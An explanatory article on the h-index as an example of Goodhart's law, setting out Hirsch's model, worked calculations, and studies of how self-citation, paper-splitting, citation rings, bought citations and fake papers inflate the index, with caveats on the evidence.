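# The h-index as a cautionary example of proxy optimization

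## What the h-index measures and why it was adopted

The h-index summarizes a researcher's publications and the citations to them in a single number. Jorge Hirsch, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 2005 as a quick way to compare scientists competing for the same jobs and grants. Universities and funders in many countries adopted it, and some researchers then found ways to raise their number without doing better research. People who write about measurement and incentives now use the index as a common example of a measure gone wrong. They include writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

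A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. To find it, sort the papers from most to least cited and go down the list until a paper has fewer citations than its position. Take a researcher with eight papers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

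The fifth paper has 5 citations, but the sixth has only 4, so h is 5. The top paper could have 1,200 citations instead of 12 and h would still be 5. The bottom three papers add nothing to h unless they gather more citations.

### Hirsch's case for the index

*An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (Hirsch, 2005) compared h with five other ways of scoring a scientist. The number of papers measures productivity but not importance. Total citations measure impact, but a few highly cited papers can inflate the total, even if the scientist was one of many coauthors, and review articles count too heavily. Citations per paper let an evaluator compare scientists of different ages, but they penalize productivity, because adding a modestly cited paper to a strong record lowers the average.

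Counting only "significant" papers, say those with more than 50 citations, avoids these faults, but the cutoff is arbitrary. In the example above, raising the cutoff from more than four citations to more than five reduces the researcher's significant papers from five to three. Hirsch's remaining candidate was the citation count of each of a scientist's top five papers. The number of papers is also arbitrary, and a committee has to compare several counts for each scientist.

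The h-index needs no outside cutoff because the cutoff depends on each researcher's own record, but the rule is still partly arbitrary. There is no particular reason to count h papers with at least h citations each rather than h papers with at least 2h citations each. The second rule would give the example researcher a 3.

The moving cutoff can also make rankings inconsistent, as Waltman and van Eck of Leiden University objected. For example, a scientist with four papers cited 4 times each has an h of 4, and another with three papers cited 6 times each has an h of 3. If each then publishes two more papers that earn 6 citations apiece, the first stays at 4 and the second rises to 5, so identical new work reverses their order. This cannot happen with a count of papers above a fixed cutoff, because the same new papers add the same amount to both scores. Waltman and van Eck therefore preferred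 a count of highly cited papers, much like the measure that Hirsch had rejected as arbitrary.

Hirsch also worked out how h should grow over a career. Suppose a scientist publishes p papers every year, and each paper gains c new citations in every later year. After n years, a paper from year y has had n − y years to collect citations, so it has c(n − y) of them. The oldest papers have the most, so the ones that count toward h are those published up to some year y, and there are py of these. At the boundary both quantities equal h:

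py = h and c(n − y) = h

Replacing y with h/p in the second equation and solving for h gives

h = cpn / (c + p)

A scientist who publishes three papers a year (p = 3), each cited six times a year (c = 6), has an h of 180/9, or 20, after ten years. The index rises by the same amount each year, here 2. Hirsch called this yearly gain m and proposed it for comparing scientists of different seniority. He concluded from the citation records of many physicists that an m of about 1 marks a successful scientist, 2 an outstanding one and 3 or more a "truly unique" one. The string theorist Edward Witten, whose h of 110 was the highest Hirsch found among physicists, had an m of 3.89. Stephen Hawking had an h of 62 and an m of 1.59.

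The formula treats c and p alike, and the smaller of the two limits h more. Hirsch found that c exceeds p in the vast majority of real records, so most scientists are limited more by their number of papers. In the example, doubling output to six papers a year raises the ten-year h from 20 to 30, while doubling the citations per paper raises it only to 24. This comparison assumes that the extra papers attract as many citations as the old ones did. Real careers are less regular, since most papers eventually stop attracting citations and scientists slow down, but the model does show that the index tends to favor publishing more papers over writing better-cited ones.

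As evidence that h tracks achievement, Hirsch examined the h-indices of physicists who had won a Nobel Prize in the previous 20 years. He included only the 76% whose names each matched one person in the citation database. Their h-indices ranged from 22 to 79, with a mean of 41, and 84% of them had an h of at least 30. He took this as a sign that the prizes reward a body of work rather than one stroke of luck. The physicists and astronomers who joined the US National Academy of Sciences in 2005 had a mean h of 44, ranging from 20 to 71.

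Hirsch's data show that eminent physicists had high h-indices, but they are weaker evidence that a high h-index identifies eminence. He had no comparison group of ordinary physicists of the same age, and a Nobel Prize may itself attract citations. The index also did not rank eminent physicists in any obvious order: the new academy members averaged slightly more than the laureates, and Hawking, who never won the prize, scored well above both averages. Unlike any later data, though, these figures show how the h-index related to recognition before anyone had a reason to raise it, because the index did not exist until 2005. Its correlation with scientific awards has since fallen.

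### From yardstick to target

Hirsch meant the index to be used in decisions from the start. The first paragraph of his paper names faculty recruitment, promotion and the award of grants as uses for such a number. In the preprint, he suggested that an h of 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, and 18 for a full professorship. The published version gives 12 for tenure. He associated an h of 15 to 20 with fellowship of the American Physical Society, and 45 or more with membership of the National Academy of Sciences.

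Hirsch attached "large error bars" to these values. He wrote that a single number "can never give more than a rough approximation" of a person's work, and that evaluators should weigh many other factors, especially in decisions as important as tenure. He warned that h varies by field. The ten most cited life scientists of 1983 to 2002 all had a higher h than the physicist Edward Witten. He also warned that papers with many coauthors inflate the h of everyone listed on them, and that scientists trying to raise their own h through self-citation would cite those of their papers that were just short of the citations needed to count.

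Hirsch also warned that h understates the contributions of scientists who wrote a few seminal papers. *Recursive index for assessing value added of individual scientific publications* (2024), a critique of how Kazakhstan evaluates its scientists, gives the example of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. His h is 18 to 21, which on Hirsch's scale is enough for a full professorship but less than half the value associated with membership in the National Academy.

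A committee that remembers the thresholds of 12 and 18 but forgets the warnings will treat them as pass marks, and candidates who know this can aim for them. The index was also easy to use. In 2005 anyone with access to Web of Science, a subscription database of citations, could sort a scientist's papers by "times cited" and read off h. SPIRES, a database of the literature in high-energy physics, added the index to its citation summaries within months. Google Scholar now shows an h-index, free of charge, for every academic who registers. The social scientist Kevin Munger (2026), in *Academia as a d-index measuring contest*, considers Google Scholar the most used source of such scores and complains that deans count work they do not read. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, attribute the appeal of metrics to their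 simplicity, low cost and apparent objectivity, which people hope will curb favoritism.

Although the h-index is well known, it is hard to establish how many evaluators use it. The most direct figure comes from a 2019 survey by the European University Association (EUA), which received replies from 260 institutions in 32 countries. Seventy percent of respondents said they used the h-index in their assessments, according to Times Higher Education's *Most European campuses ‘use journal impact factor to judge staff’*. Only the journal impact factor, which rates journals rather than papers or authors, was more widely used, at 75%. EUA's *Research Assessment in the Transition to Open Science* (2019) reports that 82% of institutions rated publication and citation metrics important or very important for decisions about research careers, compared with 74% for qualitative peer review. Turkish universities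 supplied 36% of the replies, so the sample does not represent Europe evenly, though the EUA reran its analysis without them and flagged the results that changed meaningfully.

Newer surveys cover metrics in general. In a summer 2024 survey of more than 6,600 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature, 55% said evaluators judged their work entirely or mostly by metrics (Farr, 2025, *The state of research assessment*). Respondents volunteered to answer an open online questionnaire, which had no separate question about the h-index.

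Written rules are more mixed. Lim and colleagues examined 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. They estimated that 92% use some quantitative measure of research output, most often patents or the number of publications, but that 73% do not mention citations at all. The study recorded the criteria in these documents, not how committees reach decisions, and a committee can look up a candidate's h-index whatever the policy says. Even so, a formal h requirement cannot be the norm worldwide if most policies leave citations out. In Kazakhstan, however, most rules make the index mandatory, according to the 2024 critique, whereas the University of Auckland's *Responsible metrics* tells staff that concern about the index's flaws has reduced its use.

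### Hirsch's second thoughts

In an interview with the news site Nature Index, excerpted by Library Learning Space (2020), Hirsch recalled that he had been unsure whether to publish the h-index at all and had not expected anyone outside theoretical physics to use it. But in his 2005 paper he suggested that the index should be useful in other disciplines too, and he gave figures for biologists.

Hirsch (2020) made his sharpest criticism of the index in *Superconductivity, What the H?*, a January essay for a newsletter of the American Physical Society. He wrote that he still thought most people regarded the index as an objective measure of achievement, but that it can "fail spectacularly and have severe unintended negative consequences". He compared himself to the sorcerer's apprentice. He also wrote that about half of scientists love the index and half hate it, and that a scientist's own h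 is a great predictor of which group they belong to.

The essay is mostly about physics. For about 30 years, Hirsch has argued that the standard theory of superconductivity is wrong, and he has published well over 100 papers on his alternative. Those papers account for less than a tenth of his citations. Together they have less than half as many as his four-page paper on the h-index. He is certain that they are his most important work, so he concludes that the index fails in his own case.

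He blames the index for part of the neglect. He argues that students do not question a professor whose high h certifies expertise, and that referees, who advise journals and funders, back or oppose a paper or grant depending on whether it is likely to help or hurt their own h. He gives no data for either claim, and he concedes that he may be wrong about superconductivity. But if he is right about referees, the index affects which work gets published and funded, which is a worse fault than occasionally misjudging a candidate.

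Hirsch's tone changed after 2005, but his practical advice stayed much the same. Stellenbosch University's *does the h index matter* (2020) quotes him telling hiring committees to look at the nature of the work, the discipline and the number of collaborators, because with h alone "you can end up hiring the wrong person".

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Here the goal is good research, and h is the proxy. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy: any statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse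 once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something.

Goodhart's sentence is easier to test than Strathern's, though less memorable. For the h-index, the regularity is the link between h and recognized achievement that Hirsch reported in 2005, and the pressure comes from every committee that hires, promotes or funds by h. The link could also weaken for other reasons, such as longer author lists, but Goodhart's law covers only the damage caused by the pressure.

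## How one author can raise the index alone: self-citation and paper-splitting

Researchers can respond to that pressure most simply by citing themselves. Hirsch had warned that they would target papers just below the cutoff, but he expected self-citation to distort h less than it distorts total citations, because self-citations to papers far above or below the cutoff do not change h.

The researcher with eight papers from the earlier example needs only four self-citations to gain a point. Suppose she writes two new papers. One cites her fourth, fifth and sixth papers, and the other cites the sixth again:

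| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations before | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Citations after | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Her h rises from 5 to 6, or 20%, while her total citations rise from 47 to 51, or 8.5%. The next point takes more self-citations. To reach 7, she needs another six, spread over at least three more papers, because her seventh paper is three citations short and each new paper can cite it only once.

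Two researchers simulated this tactic in a 2011 paper. Their imaginary author publishes three papers a year for 20 years, and each paper cites three of the author's earlier ones. Other people's citations arrive at random, at an average of 1.5 per paper per year. The simulation compared three ways of placing the self-citations: at random, on the author's latest papers (a common habit among real researchers), or on the papers at the cutoff and just below it. The author who aimed at the cutoff finished with an h of 19, compared with 14 for the one who cited at random. Both made the same number of self-citations, so the difference came entirely from placement. With ten self-citations per paper, aiming at the cutoff raised the author's h to about 30. The advantage shrank as other people cited the author more, and eventually disappeared.

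The same researchers proposed the q-index to detect this tactic. A self-citation scores 1 if it goes to a paper with the same number of citations as the last paper that counts toward h. It scores 1/2 for a paper at the next lower citation count, 1/3 at the one below that, and so on. Self-citations to papers above the cutoff score nothing. The q-index is the author's average score per published paper. In the simulation, it clearly separated the aiming author from the other two, but the researchers had not yet tried it on real people. It also requires the date of every citation, which many databases record poorly.

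Sandnes (2020), in *A simple back-of-the-envelope test for self-citations*, offers a cruder test that divides h squared by total citations, both of which are public. Using data on more than 100,000 researchers, he found that a result of 0.35 or more suggests a high rate of self-citation and a result below 0.2 a low one. These limits fit Hirsch's observation that a physicist's total citations are usually three to five times h squared, which corresponds to results between 0.2 and 0.33. However, a short record can score high without self-citation, as the eight-paper record does, with a result of 0.53 before the author adds any self-citations.

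### Innocent self-citation

In *Self-citation corrections for the Hirsch index* (2007), Schreiber distinguished three motives for self-citation. Authors cite their earlier papers to avoid repeating methods and results, which is legitimate. They also cite their own papers because they know them best, which he considered questionable if they do it often. And some want to raise their citation count. Schreiber, a physicist with an h-index of 27, noticed that one more citation to his 28th most-cited paper would raise his index. It was the first paper he had coauthored, and he thought nobody else was likely to cite it again.

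Schreiber then recalculated h for 16 physicists, including himself and Hirsch, after removing every citation that came from any author of the cited paper. Hirsch's index fell from 50 to 45, a loss of 10%. Schreiber's fell from 27 to 22, and a younger colleague's from 13 to 7, a loss of 46%. The typical loss was about 20%. The correction can also change rankings. The younger colleague started above a physicist whose index fell from 10 to 8, but ended up below that physicist. Schreiber chose people whose work he knew, so the sample is not representative, but the results cast doubt on Hirsch's expectation that the correction would usually be negligible. The percentage losses were largest among scientists with a low h, many of them at the stage when committees decide whether to hire or promote them.

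Subtracting self-citations may not remove their full effect, because they also draw attention to the earlier paper. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, cite an estimate by Fowler and Aksnes that each additional self-citation leads to about three more citations from others within five years.

### Italy's citation thresholds

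Comparing researchers before and after a rule change helps show whether they cite themselves more when their careers depend on it. Italy comes closest to providing a natural experiment. A 2010 reform required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain a national qualification first, and the criteria appeared in June 2012. In the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, the qualification used three indicators: journal articles, citations and the h-index. A committee of five would judge candidates' work only if they beat the median of professors already at the rank they sought on at least two of these. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich point out in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* that the indicators included self-citations.

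The citation indicators applied in 109 of 184 subject areas, according to Abramo and colleagues. These included all of mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, but no part of law, economics or political science. The first round used a variant called the contemporary h-index, which gives less weight to citations of older papers. Candidates could also meet the thresholds through their article and total citation counts alone. Italy is therefore a test of citation thresholds in general, since the h-index was one of several targets.

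In *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed 886 scientists from 2002 to 2014 in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, where the citation indicators applied, and in applied economics, where they did not. Self-citations did not rise significantly in applied economics. In managerial engineering they rose between 2011 and 2014 by 179% for assistant professors, 91% for associate professors and 43% for full professors. Assistant professors' self-citations rose by 73% in psychiatry and 33% in genetics. The percentages are large partly because the starting points were low, and the 179% rise amounts to 0.85 more self-citations per article. But the increases were largest among junior and less cited scientists, who had the most to gain, as one would expect from strategic behavior. The study's main weakness is that it covers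 few fields. Abramo and colleagues object that three out of 109 are too few for a general conclusion, and a single comparison field is a weak control group.

Baccini and colleagues looked at whole countries instead. Their measure, "inwardness", is the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country, so it captures both self-citations and citations traded between compatriots. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, close to the average of 1.2 for the 11 rich countries in the study. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.3 points, to 30.7%, while the average rise was 4.0. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields. International collaboration, which raises inwardness automatically, had not grown unusually fast in Italy, and the researchers thought it implausible that Italians in so many fields had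 suddenly begun to specialize in topics of national interest. They concluded that strategic citing was the most likely explanation.

The increase seems solid. Singh Chawla (2019) reports in *Researchers in Italy are increasingly citing researchers in Italy* that Ludo Waltman, the Leiden information scientist whose criticism of h appeared earlier, obtained essentially the same result from a different database. The cause is less certain. Italy's evaluation agency replied that inwardness had begun to rise before the 2010 reform. Baccini and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that because researchers cite papers from previous years, a change in their habits after 2011 also raises the figures for papers published before then.

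Economics, one of the 23 fields, is a harder problem for their explanation. The qualification did not count citations in economics, and Seeber and colleagues found no significant rise in self-citations there. Economists may still have felt some pressure, because a separate national research assessment used citation data. But an increase that extends well beyond the fields with citation thresholds probably has other causes as well.

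D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, disputed that Italy's most cited scientists had a serious self-citation problem. In a database of the world's roughly 100,000 most cited scientists, they found that Italians cited themselves about as much as Germans, French and Japanese did, and no more in 2017 than over their whole careers. This is consistent with Seeber and colleagues' findings, because scientists far above the thresholds had little reason to inflate their counts. Ciavarella and D'Antuono (2019), in *The real reasons behind Italy's rise in scientific citations*, suggest that young researchers hoping to qualify may have caused part of the national increase. They add that the committees were free to discount suspicious self-citations.

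The best estimate of the size of the effect comes from Abramo and colleagues, who tracked 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds from 2008 to 2017. They counted only citations by the professors themselves, not by their coauthors. Self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 in the first five years to 2.00 in the next five. Part of this increase has an innocent explanation, since professors who have published more have more of their own work to cite. After adjusting for the number of earlier papers, coauthors, breadth of research and other factors, the researchers put the increase at 9.5%. It differed according to what professors stood to gain:

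| Position after the 2012 round | Increase in self-citation rate |
|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors who had not qualified | 15.0% |
| Full professors | 9.9% |
| Assistant professors qualified for the next rank | 4.2% |
| Associate professors qualified for full professor | 3.3% |

Professors who still needed the qualification increased their self-citation most, and those who had just obtained the highest one increased it least. Full professors needed no qualification, but they had to pass similar thresholds to sit on the committees. Some of the gap may be a statistical artifact, because those who qualified in 2012 had unusually high self-citation rates beforehand, and such rates tend to fall back toward the average. The study also had no comparison group from fields without citation thresholds.

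An increase of 9.5% is about one extra self-citation for every six papers. At that rate, the researcher in the eight-paper example would have to write about 24 new papers to produce the four self-citations she needs, even if every one went to a paper that needed it. Before adjustment, 41% of professors did not raise their self-citation rate, and only 22 of 14,259 showed an extreme jump. Abramo and colleagues caution that even a real change in behavior is not necessarily cheating, because professors who know that evaluators will count citations may take more care to credit their own relevant work.

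Italy may not be unusual in this respect. Baccini and Petrovich (2023), in *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, found anomalous self-citation trends in 12 countries, including Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Italy. They attribute the trends to national policies that reward citations directly or indirectly.

### Extreme self-citers

A few researchers depend heavily on self-citation. In the 2017 data used by D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 48 of the 2,303 Italian researchers, or 2.1%, had at least as many self-citations as citations from other people. The share was 0.5% in Germany and 0.2% in the United States. Over whole careers, nobody in the database had more self-citations than citations from others.

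These figures can be misleading because the database counts a citation as a self-citation whenever the two papers share any author, so a researcher can have a high rate because a coauthor often cites their joint papers. Abramo and colleagues examined the case of an Italian bioscientist with a self-citation rate of 92% in the database. When they counted only citations from papers she had written or cowritten, the rate fell below 25%. She had coauthored nearly all her papers with a far more prolific colleague who often cited his own work. A committee that screened candidates by the published rate would have wrongly suspected her.

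More recent data link self-citation with retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper. Baas (2025) matched retraction records to a list of 217,097 scientists who rank in the top 2% of their subfields by career citation impact. Of these, 7,083 (3.3%) had at least one retracted paper, and they had higher self-citation rates than the rest. They had also published more papers over shorter careers, which gave them more of their own work to cite. Because of this, and because some retractions result from honest mistakes, the link is weak evidence that heavy self-citers are dishonest.

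### Splitting one study into several papers

Italy abolished its national qualification in July 2026, according to Eurydice's *National reforms in higher education* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Universities* attributes the decision mainly to the number of qualified people without a post, rather than to gaming. More than 71,000 people had qualified since 2012, but fewer than 40,000 had obtained a post. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that candidates will now declare that they meet centrally set requirements, which under the reform bill would include minimums for the quantity and continuity of their publications. A minimum quantity gives candidates a reason to split one study into several papers.

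Paper-splitting raises the number of papers, but its effect on h is less clear because each piece is likely to attract fewer citations than the whole. Hirsch's formula for h after n years, cpn / (c + p), allows a rough estimate of this effect, though he did not make one himself. Here p is the number of papers published a year and c is the number of citations each paper gains a year.

Suppose the author splits every paper in half and each half attracts half the citations. Then p doubles, c halves and total citations stay the same. The new index is

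h′ = cpn / (c/2 + 2p)

This is larger than h whenever c is greater than 2p. The scientist in the earlier example, with three papers a year and six citations a year to each, is at the boundary, so would gain nothing by splitting. An author with two papers a year and 12 citations a year to each would raise h after ten years from 17 to 24 by splitting, with the same research and the same number of citations.

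Most of the physicists Hirsch examined would have gained. He found that total citations are usually between three and five times h squared. In his model, the middle of that range corresponds to a c that is 5.83 times p, and halving every paper then raises h by 39%. At the two ends of the range, the gain is 22% and 49%. Splitting papers further soon stops helping:

| Papers per study (c = 5.83p) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
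|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in h | 0% | +39% | +38% | +25% | +11% | −2% |

The index peaks when splitting has lowered the citations per paper, c, and raised the number of papers, p, until the two are equal. Here that happens at about 2.4 pieces per study. Splitting further adds papers, but too few of them have enough citations to count.

All of this assumes that the two halves together attract as many citations as the whole paper would have. They might attract more, if later authors cite both, or fewer, if neither half is interesting on its own. But when c is 5.83 times p, h stays the same even if each half attracts only 26% of the citations that the full paper would have received, so an author could lose almost half of all their citations by splitting papers without lowering h.

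There is less evidence about how often researchers do this. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analyzed data on more than 120 million papers and found trends consistent with widespread splitting. The average paper shrank from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who began publishing in 2000 produced an average of 4.05 papers in their first ten years, compared with 1.55 for those who began in 1950. The average number of authors per paper also grew, from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014, which lets researchers add papers to their records without writing more. Fire and Guestrin regard these trends as an example of Goodhart's law.

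The h-index cannot explain most of this decline. Papers had already shrunk to 10.1 pages by 1990, so more than two-thirds of the decline came at least 15 years before Hirsch proposed his index. Pressure to publish more papers existed long before 2005 and could account for some of it, but so could changes in journals' formats or in the kinds of research people do. Page counts also don't show whether a short paper reports half a study or describes a complete one briefly.

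In Fire and Guestrin's data on 3.29 million papers, longer papers received slightly more citations within five years, but the correlation was only 0.13. If length matters so little, splitting a long paper into two short ones might increase the total number of citations. The data compare different studies, though, and a short paper that reports a complete result may attract more interest than half of a longer one. A better test would compare similar studies published whole or in parts.

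Intent is even harder to establish, because researchers can have sound reasons to divide a project. They may report a clinical trial's main result years before its long-term follow-up. A team may describe a new dataset in one paper so that others can use it, and publish its own findings in another. A project that spans two disciplines may need a separate paper for each audience. Splitting becomes a problem when the pieces share a question, a method and a body of data, and readers need all of them to judge the result. Even then, an evaluator cannot see the single paper the authors could have written, and the authors can nearly always give a scientific reason for the division.

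## How groups and sellers raise the index: citation rings, bought citations and fake papers

An evaluator who suspects self-citation can subtract it, as Schreiber did for his 16 physicists. A citation ring is a group of researchers who cite one another, or get others to cite them, to raise their counts. Because each member's extra citations come from someone else, subtracting self-citations does not remove them unless the members also write papers together.

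Self-citers need a new paper for every citation they add to an old one, but members of a ring can get those citations from each other's papers. Suppose ten researchers each publish three papers a year, and every paper cites two papers by each of the other nine members. Each paper then carries 18 extra references, and each member gains 54 citations a year, or 540 over ten years. An h of 23 requires at least 23 × 23 = 529 citations, so with careful placement every member could reach 23 in that time, above Hirsch's mark for a full professorship, even if nobody outside the ring ever cited them.

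Researchers in a small field often cite one another for good reasons, so frequent mutual citation does not prove that they agreed to trade citations.

### The allegations about Thippa Reddy Gadekallu

Retraction Watch (2026), a news site that covers research misconduct, investigated the computer scientist Thippa Reddy Gadekallu of Zhejiang A&F University in China. It reported that he had risen from obscurity to an h-index of 75 in less than a decade and had more than 1,000 coauthors. Its yearly figures add up to 441 papers, nearly all from the past ten years. They include 93 in 2023, about one every four days.

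The main allegation is coercive citation, in which a reviewer or editor demands that authors add citations the paper does not need. In April 2021 Hung-Wen Chiu, a biomedical engineer in Taiwan, submitted a paper on classifying medical images to PLOS One, where Gadekallu was the editor handling it. Both reviewers asked Chiu to cite two of Gadekallu's articles and two by one of his collaborators. One reviewer linked to the collaborator's Google Scholar profile and told Chiu to "cite related papers". Chiu considered the request inappropriate but added one of the four. Gadekallu accepted the paper five days after receiving the revision.

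In *The Extortionists*, an article on the blog For Better Science, Oviedo-García (2025) examined 31 articles that Gadekallu had edited, 29 of them for PLOS One. The reviewers asked for citations to 79 papers, 35 of which Gadekallu had coauthored. She also found four reviews for other journals in which Gadekallu asked authors to cite his work. Chiu did not belong to the alleged ring, so a search for people who cite one another would not have found the citation he added. Oviedo-García could trace such requests only because some journals publish their reviews.

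Gadekallu told Retraction Watch, "I categorically deny any behind the scenes coordination, pressure, or exchange regarding citations." He acknowledged that he typically relied on collaborators to review papers, and he attributed his rise to rigorous work in fast-moving fields. PLOS One dismissed him from its editorial board in October 2024, and its publisher said in 2026 that its investigation was still open.

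The published reviews show that reviewers repeatedly asked for citations to the editor's work, but not that he told them to, or how much the requests contributed to his h-index. There are 35 documented requests, while his papers have about 23,000 citations. Most reviews are confidential, so the true number of requests may be much higher. But even if each of the 949 or more papers he has reviewed had added three citations to his work, the total would be about 2,850, or an eighth of his citations. The rest must have come from elsewhere, which may include his network, as the allegations suggest, and ordinary readers of his many survey articles, which tend to attract citations.

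The speed of Gadekallu's rise is weaker evidence than it looks. David Robert Grimes, who analyzed the records for Retraction Watch, found that Gadekallu's h-index went from 10 to 27, then 50, then 69 in successive years. The very prolific John Ioannidis has never gained more than 16 in a year. However, the same data show 4,057 citations for 2020 and only 239 for 2025, which suggests that citations are grouped by the year the cited paper appeared. If so, 27 is the h-index his papers up to 2020 have earned by now, not the one he had in 2020, and the comparison with Ioannidis is invalid. Grimes said that no test provides "a smoking gun for metric manipulation".

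### Buying citations

A researcher without a network can pay for citations instead. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched more than 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for sudden jumps in citations. They found 1,016 established authors whose citations had grown at least tenfold in a single year, and whose increase that year made up at least a quarter of their total. For 114 of these, a single paper had cited the author at least 18 times. The team then studied five of the most extreme cases.

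On average, 96% of the five authors' citations in their peak year were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43% for similar authors. The researchers also read the ten papers that cited each author most. In 18 of these 50 papers, all the references to the author appeared only in the bibliography, not in the text. The researchers describe another scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers, all in one year. If every paper cited the same 45 works, these 2,025 citations would produce an h-index of 45, the highest possible from that number of citations.

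To test whether citations were for sale, the team posed as a buyer, a fictional author at a fictional university. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news under the author's name. The papers cited only one another, and the team posted them on preprint servers, which host papers without peer review. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, the totals expected if each paper cited the other 19.

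The team then contacted a website that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The seller offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. The team paid $300 and sent ten of the fictional author's papers. Four papers containing the citations appeared on Google Scholar after 33 days, and a fifth after 40. Four of the five were in the same special issue of a journal devoted mainly to chemistry. They also cited other authors in bulk, which suggests the seller was serving several customers at once.

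Fifty citations spread evenly over ten papers, five each, would have left the fictional author's h at 19, because the other ten papers would still have had only 19 citations each. The same service would help the earlier researcher with eight papers more. If five new papers each cited all eight of hers, her h would rise from 5 to 7, using only 40 of the 50 citations. Small packages help most when h is low, as it usually is for people seeking their first permanent job.

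One purchase proves that the trade exists but doesn't show how common it is. The search was designed to catch extreme cases, so it would miss a customer who bought a few dozen citations a year. An irregular profile also doesn't prove a purchase. The team did find evidence of a motive in its survey of faculty at ten leading universities. Most respondents said they considered citations when evaluating candidates, and over 60% of those relied mainly on Google Scholar. These percentages are rough because only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied.

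### Two experiments with invented papers

Fake citations raise some h-indexes more than others. In *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas described a test on their own profiles. They made six documents by pasting together text from their research group's website and running it through Google Translate, then credited them to an invented author, Marco Alberto Pantani-Contador. Each document cited the same 129 papers by the group. The researchers put the documents on a university website in April 2012, and Google Scholar counted the citations within a month.

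Richardson (2024), in *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry*, copied the method of a business that sold citations. He used Mathgen, a program that generates meaningless mathematics papers, to produce 12 papers listing his grandmother's cat, Larry, as the author and 12 more that each cited all of Larry's papers. Google Scholar missed the citations to one of Larry's papers, so the cat received 132 citations instead of 144. The project took about an hour of manual work.

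| Author | Fake papers citing the author | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 6 | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 |
| Torres-Salinas | 6 | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 |
| Robinson-García | 6 | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 |
| Larry the cat | 12 | 0 → 132 | 0 → 11 |

Torres-Salinas gained more citations than Larry, but his h rose by only two points, to 11. To reach 12, he needed 12 papers with at least 12 citations each. Six fake papers can add at most six citations to any one paper, so 12 of his papers needed to have at least six citations already, and fewer did. The fake papers cited 32 of his papers, but only 11 papers count toward an h of 11, so about two-thirds of the new citations went to papers that still did not count.

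Larry reached an h-index of 11 with close to the fewest citations possible. That score requires at least 121 citations, and he had 132, spread evenly over 11 papers. He also started from zero, and early points take fewer citations. With perfect placement, the first point takes one citation and the eleventh takes 21.

An established researcher's h can also be easy to inflate. After the experiment, 17 of Torres-Salinas's papers had at least ten citations each. The six fake papers could account for at most six of each paper's citations, so each had at least four others. If 12 fake papers had cited all 17, each would have had at least 16 citations. His h would then have risen to at least 16, a gain of at least seven points instead of two.

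### Paper mills

A paper mill, a business that produces and sells fabricated or low-quality research papers, can sell citations along with the papers. The statistician Adrian Barnett of Queensland University of Technology and colleagues searched for signs of this in 33,159 papers published between 2012 and 2023 in 20 high-impact cancer journals. They used a language model they had trained to recognize features of retracted paper-mill products, such as odd phrases that help copied text evade plagiarism checks. The model flagged 4,085 papers, or 12.3%, according to the Chinese report *Fake paper-mill papers are cited twice as much as real ones* (Xu, 2026). The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, with the widest gap in the first years after publication, and they tended to cite other flagged papers. Barnett attributes this to customers getting citations with the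 papers they buy.

Adam Day, founder of the research-data company Clear Skies, objected that the tool is known to flag some genuine papers and the effect on the results is unclear. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may be genuine, but the sample is too large for this to change the overall trends.

The tool could have made many errors. France's Institut national du cancer reports that it was 91% accurate in an earlier study, but does not say how often it flags genuine papers. If it flagged just 5% of them, about 1,500 of the 4,085 flagged papers would be false alarms. Errors unrelated to citations would make the two groups more alike, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The greater danger is that the tool wrongly flags a type of genuine paper that attracts many citations, an error that a large sample does not correct. However, Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread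 Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers had fewer readers than the others despite their extra citations. This favors Barnett's interpretation, because popular genuine papers would be expected to have more readers.

The study measured the citations of papers, not the h-indices of the people who wrote or bought them. One extra paper can raise its buyer's h by at most one, however often others cite it, unless it cites the buyer's earlier work.

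### Countermeasures and how people adapt

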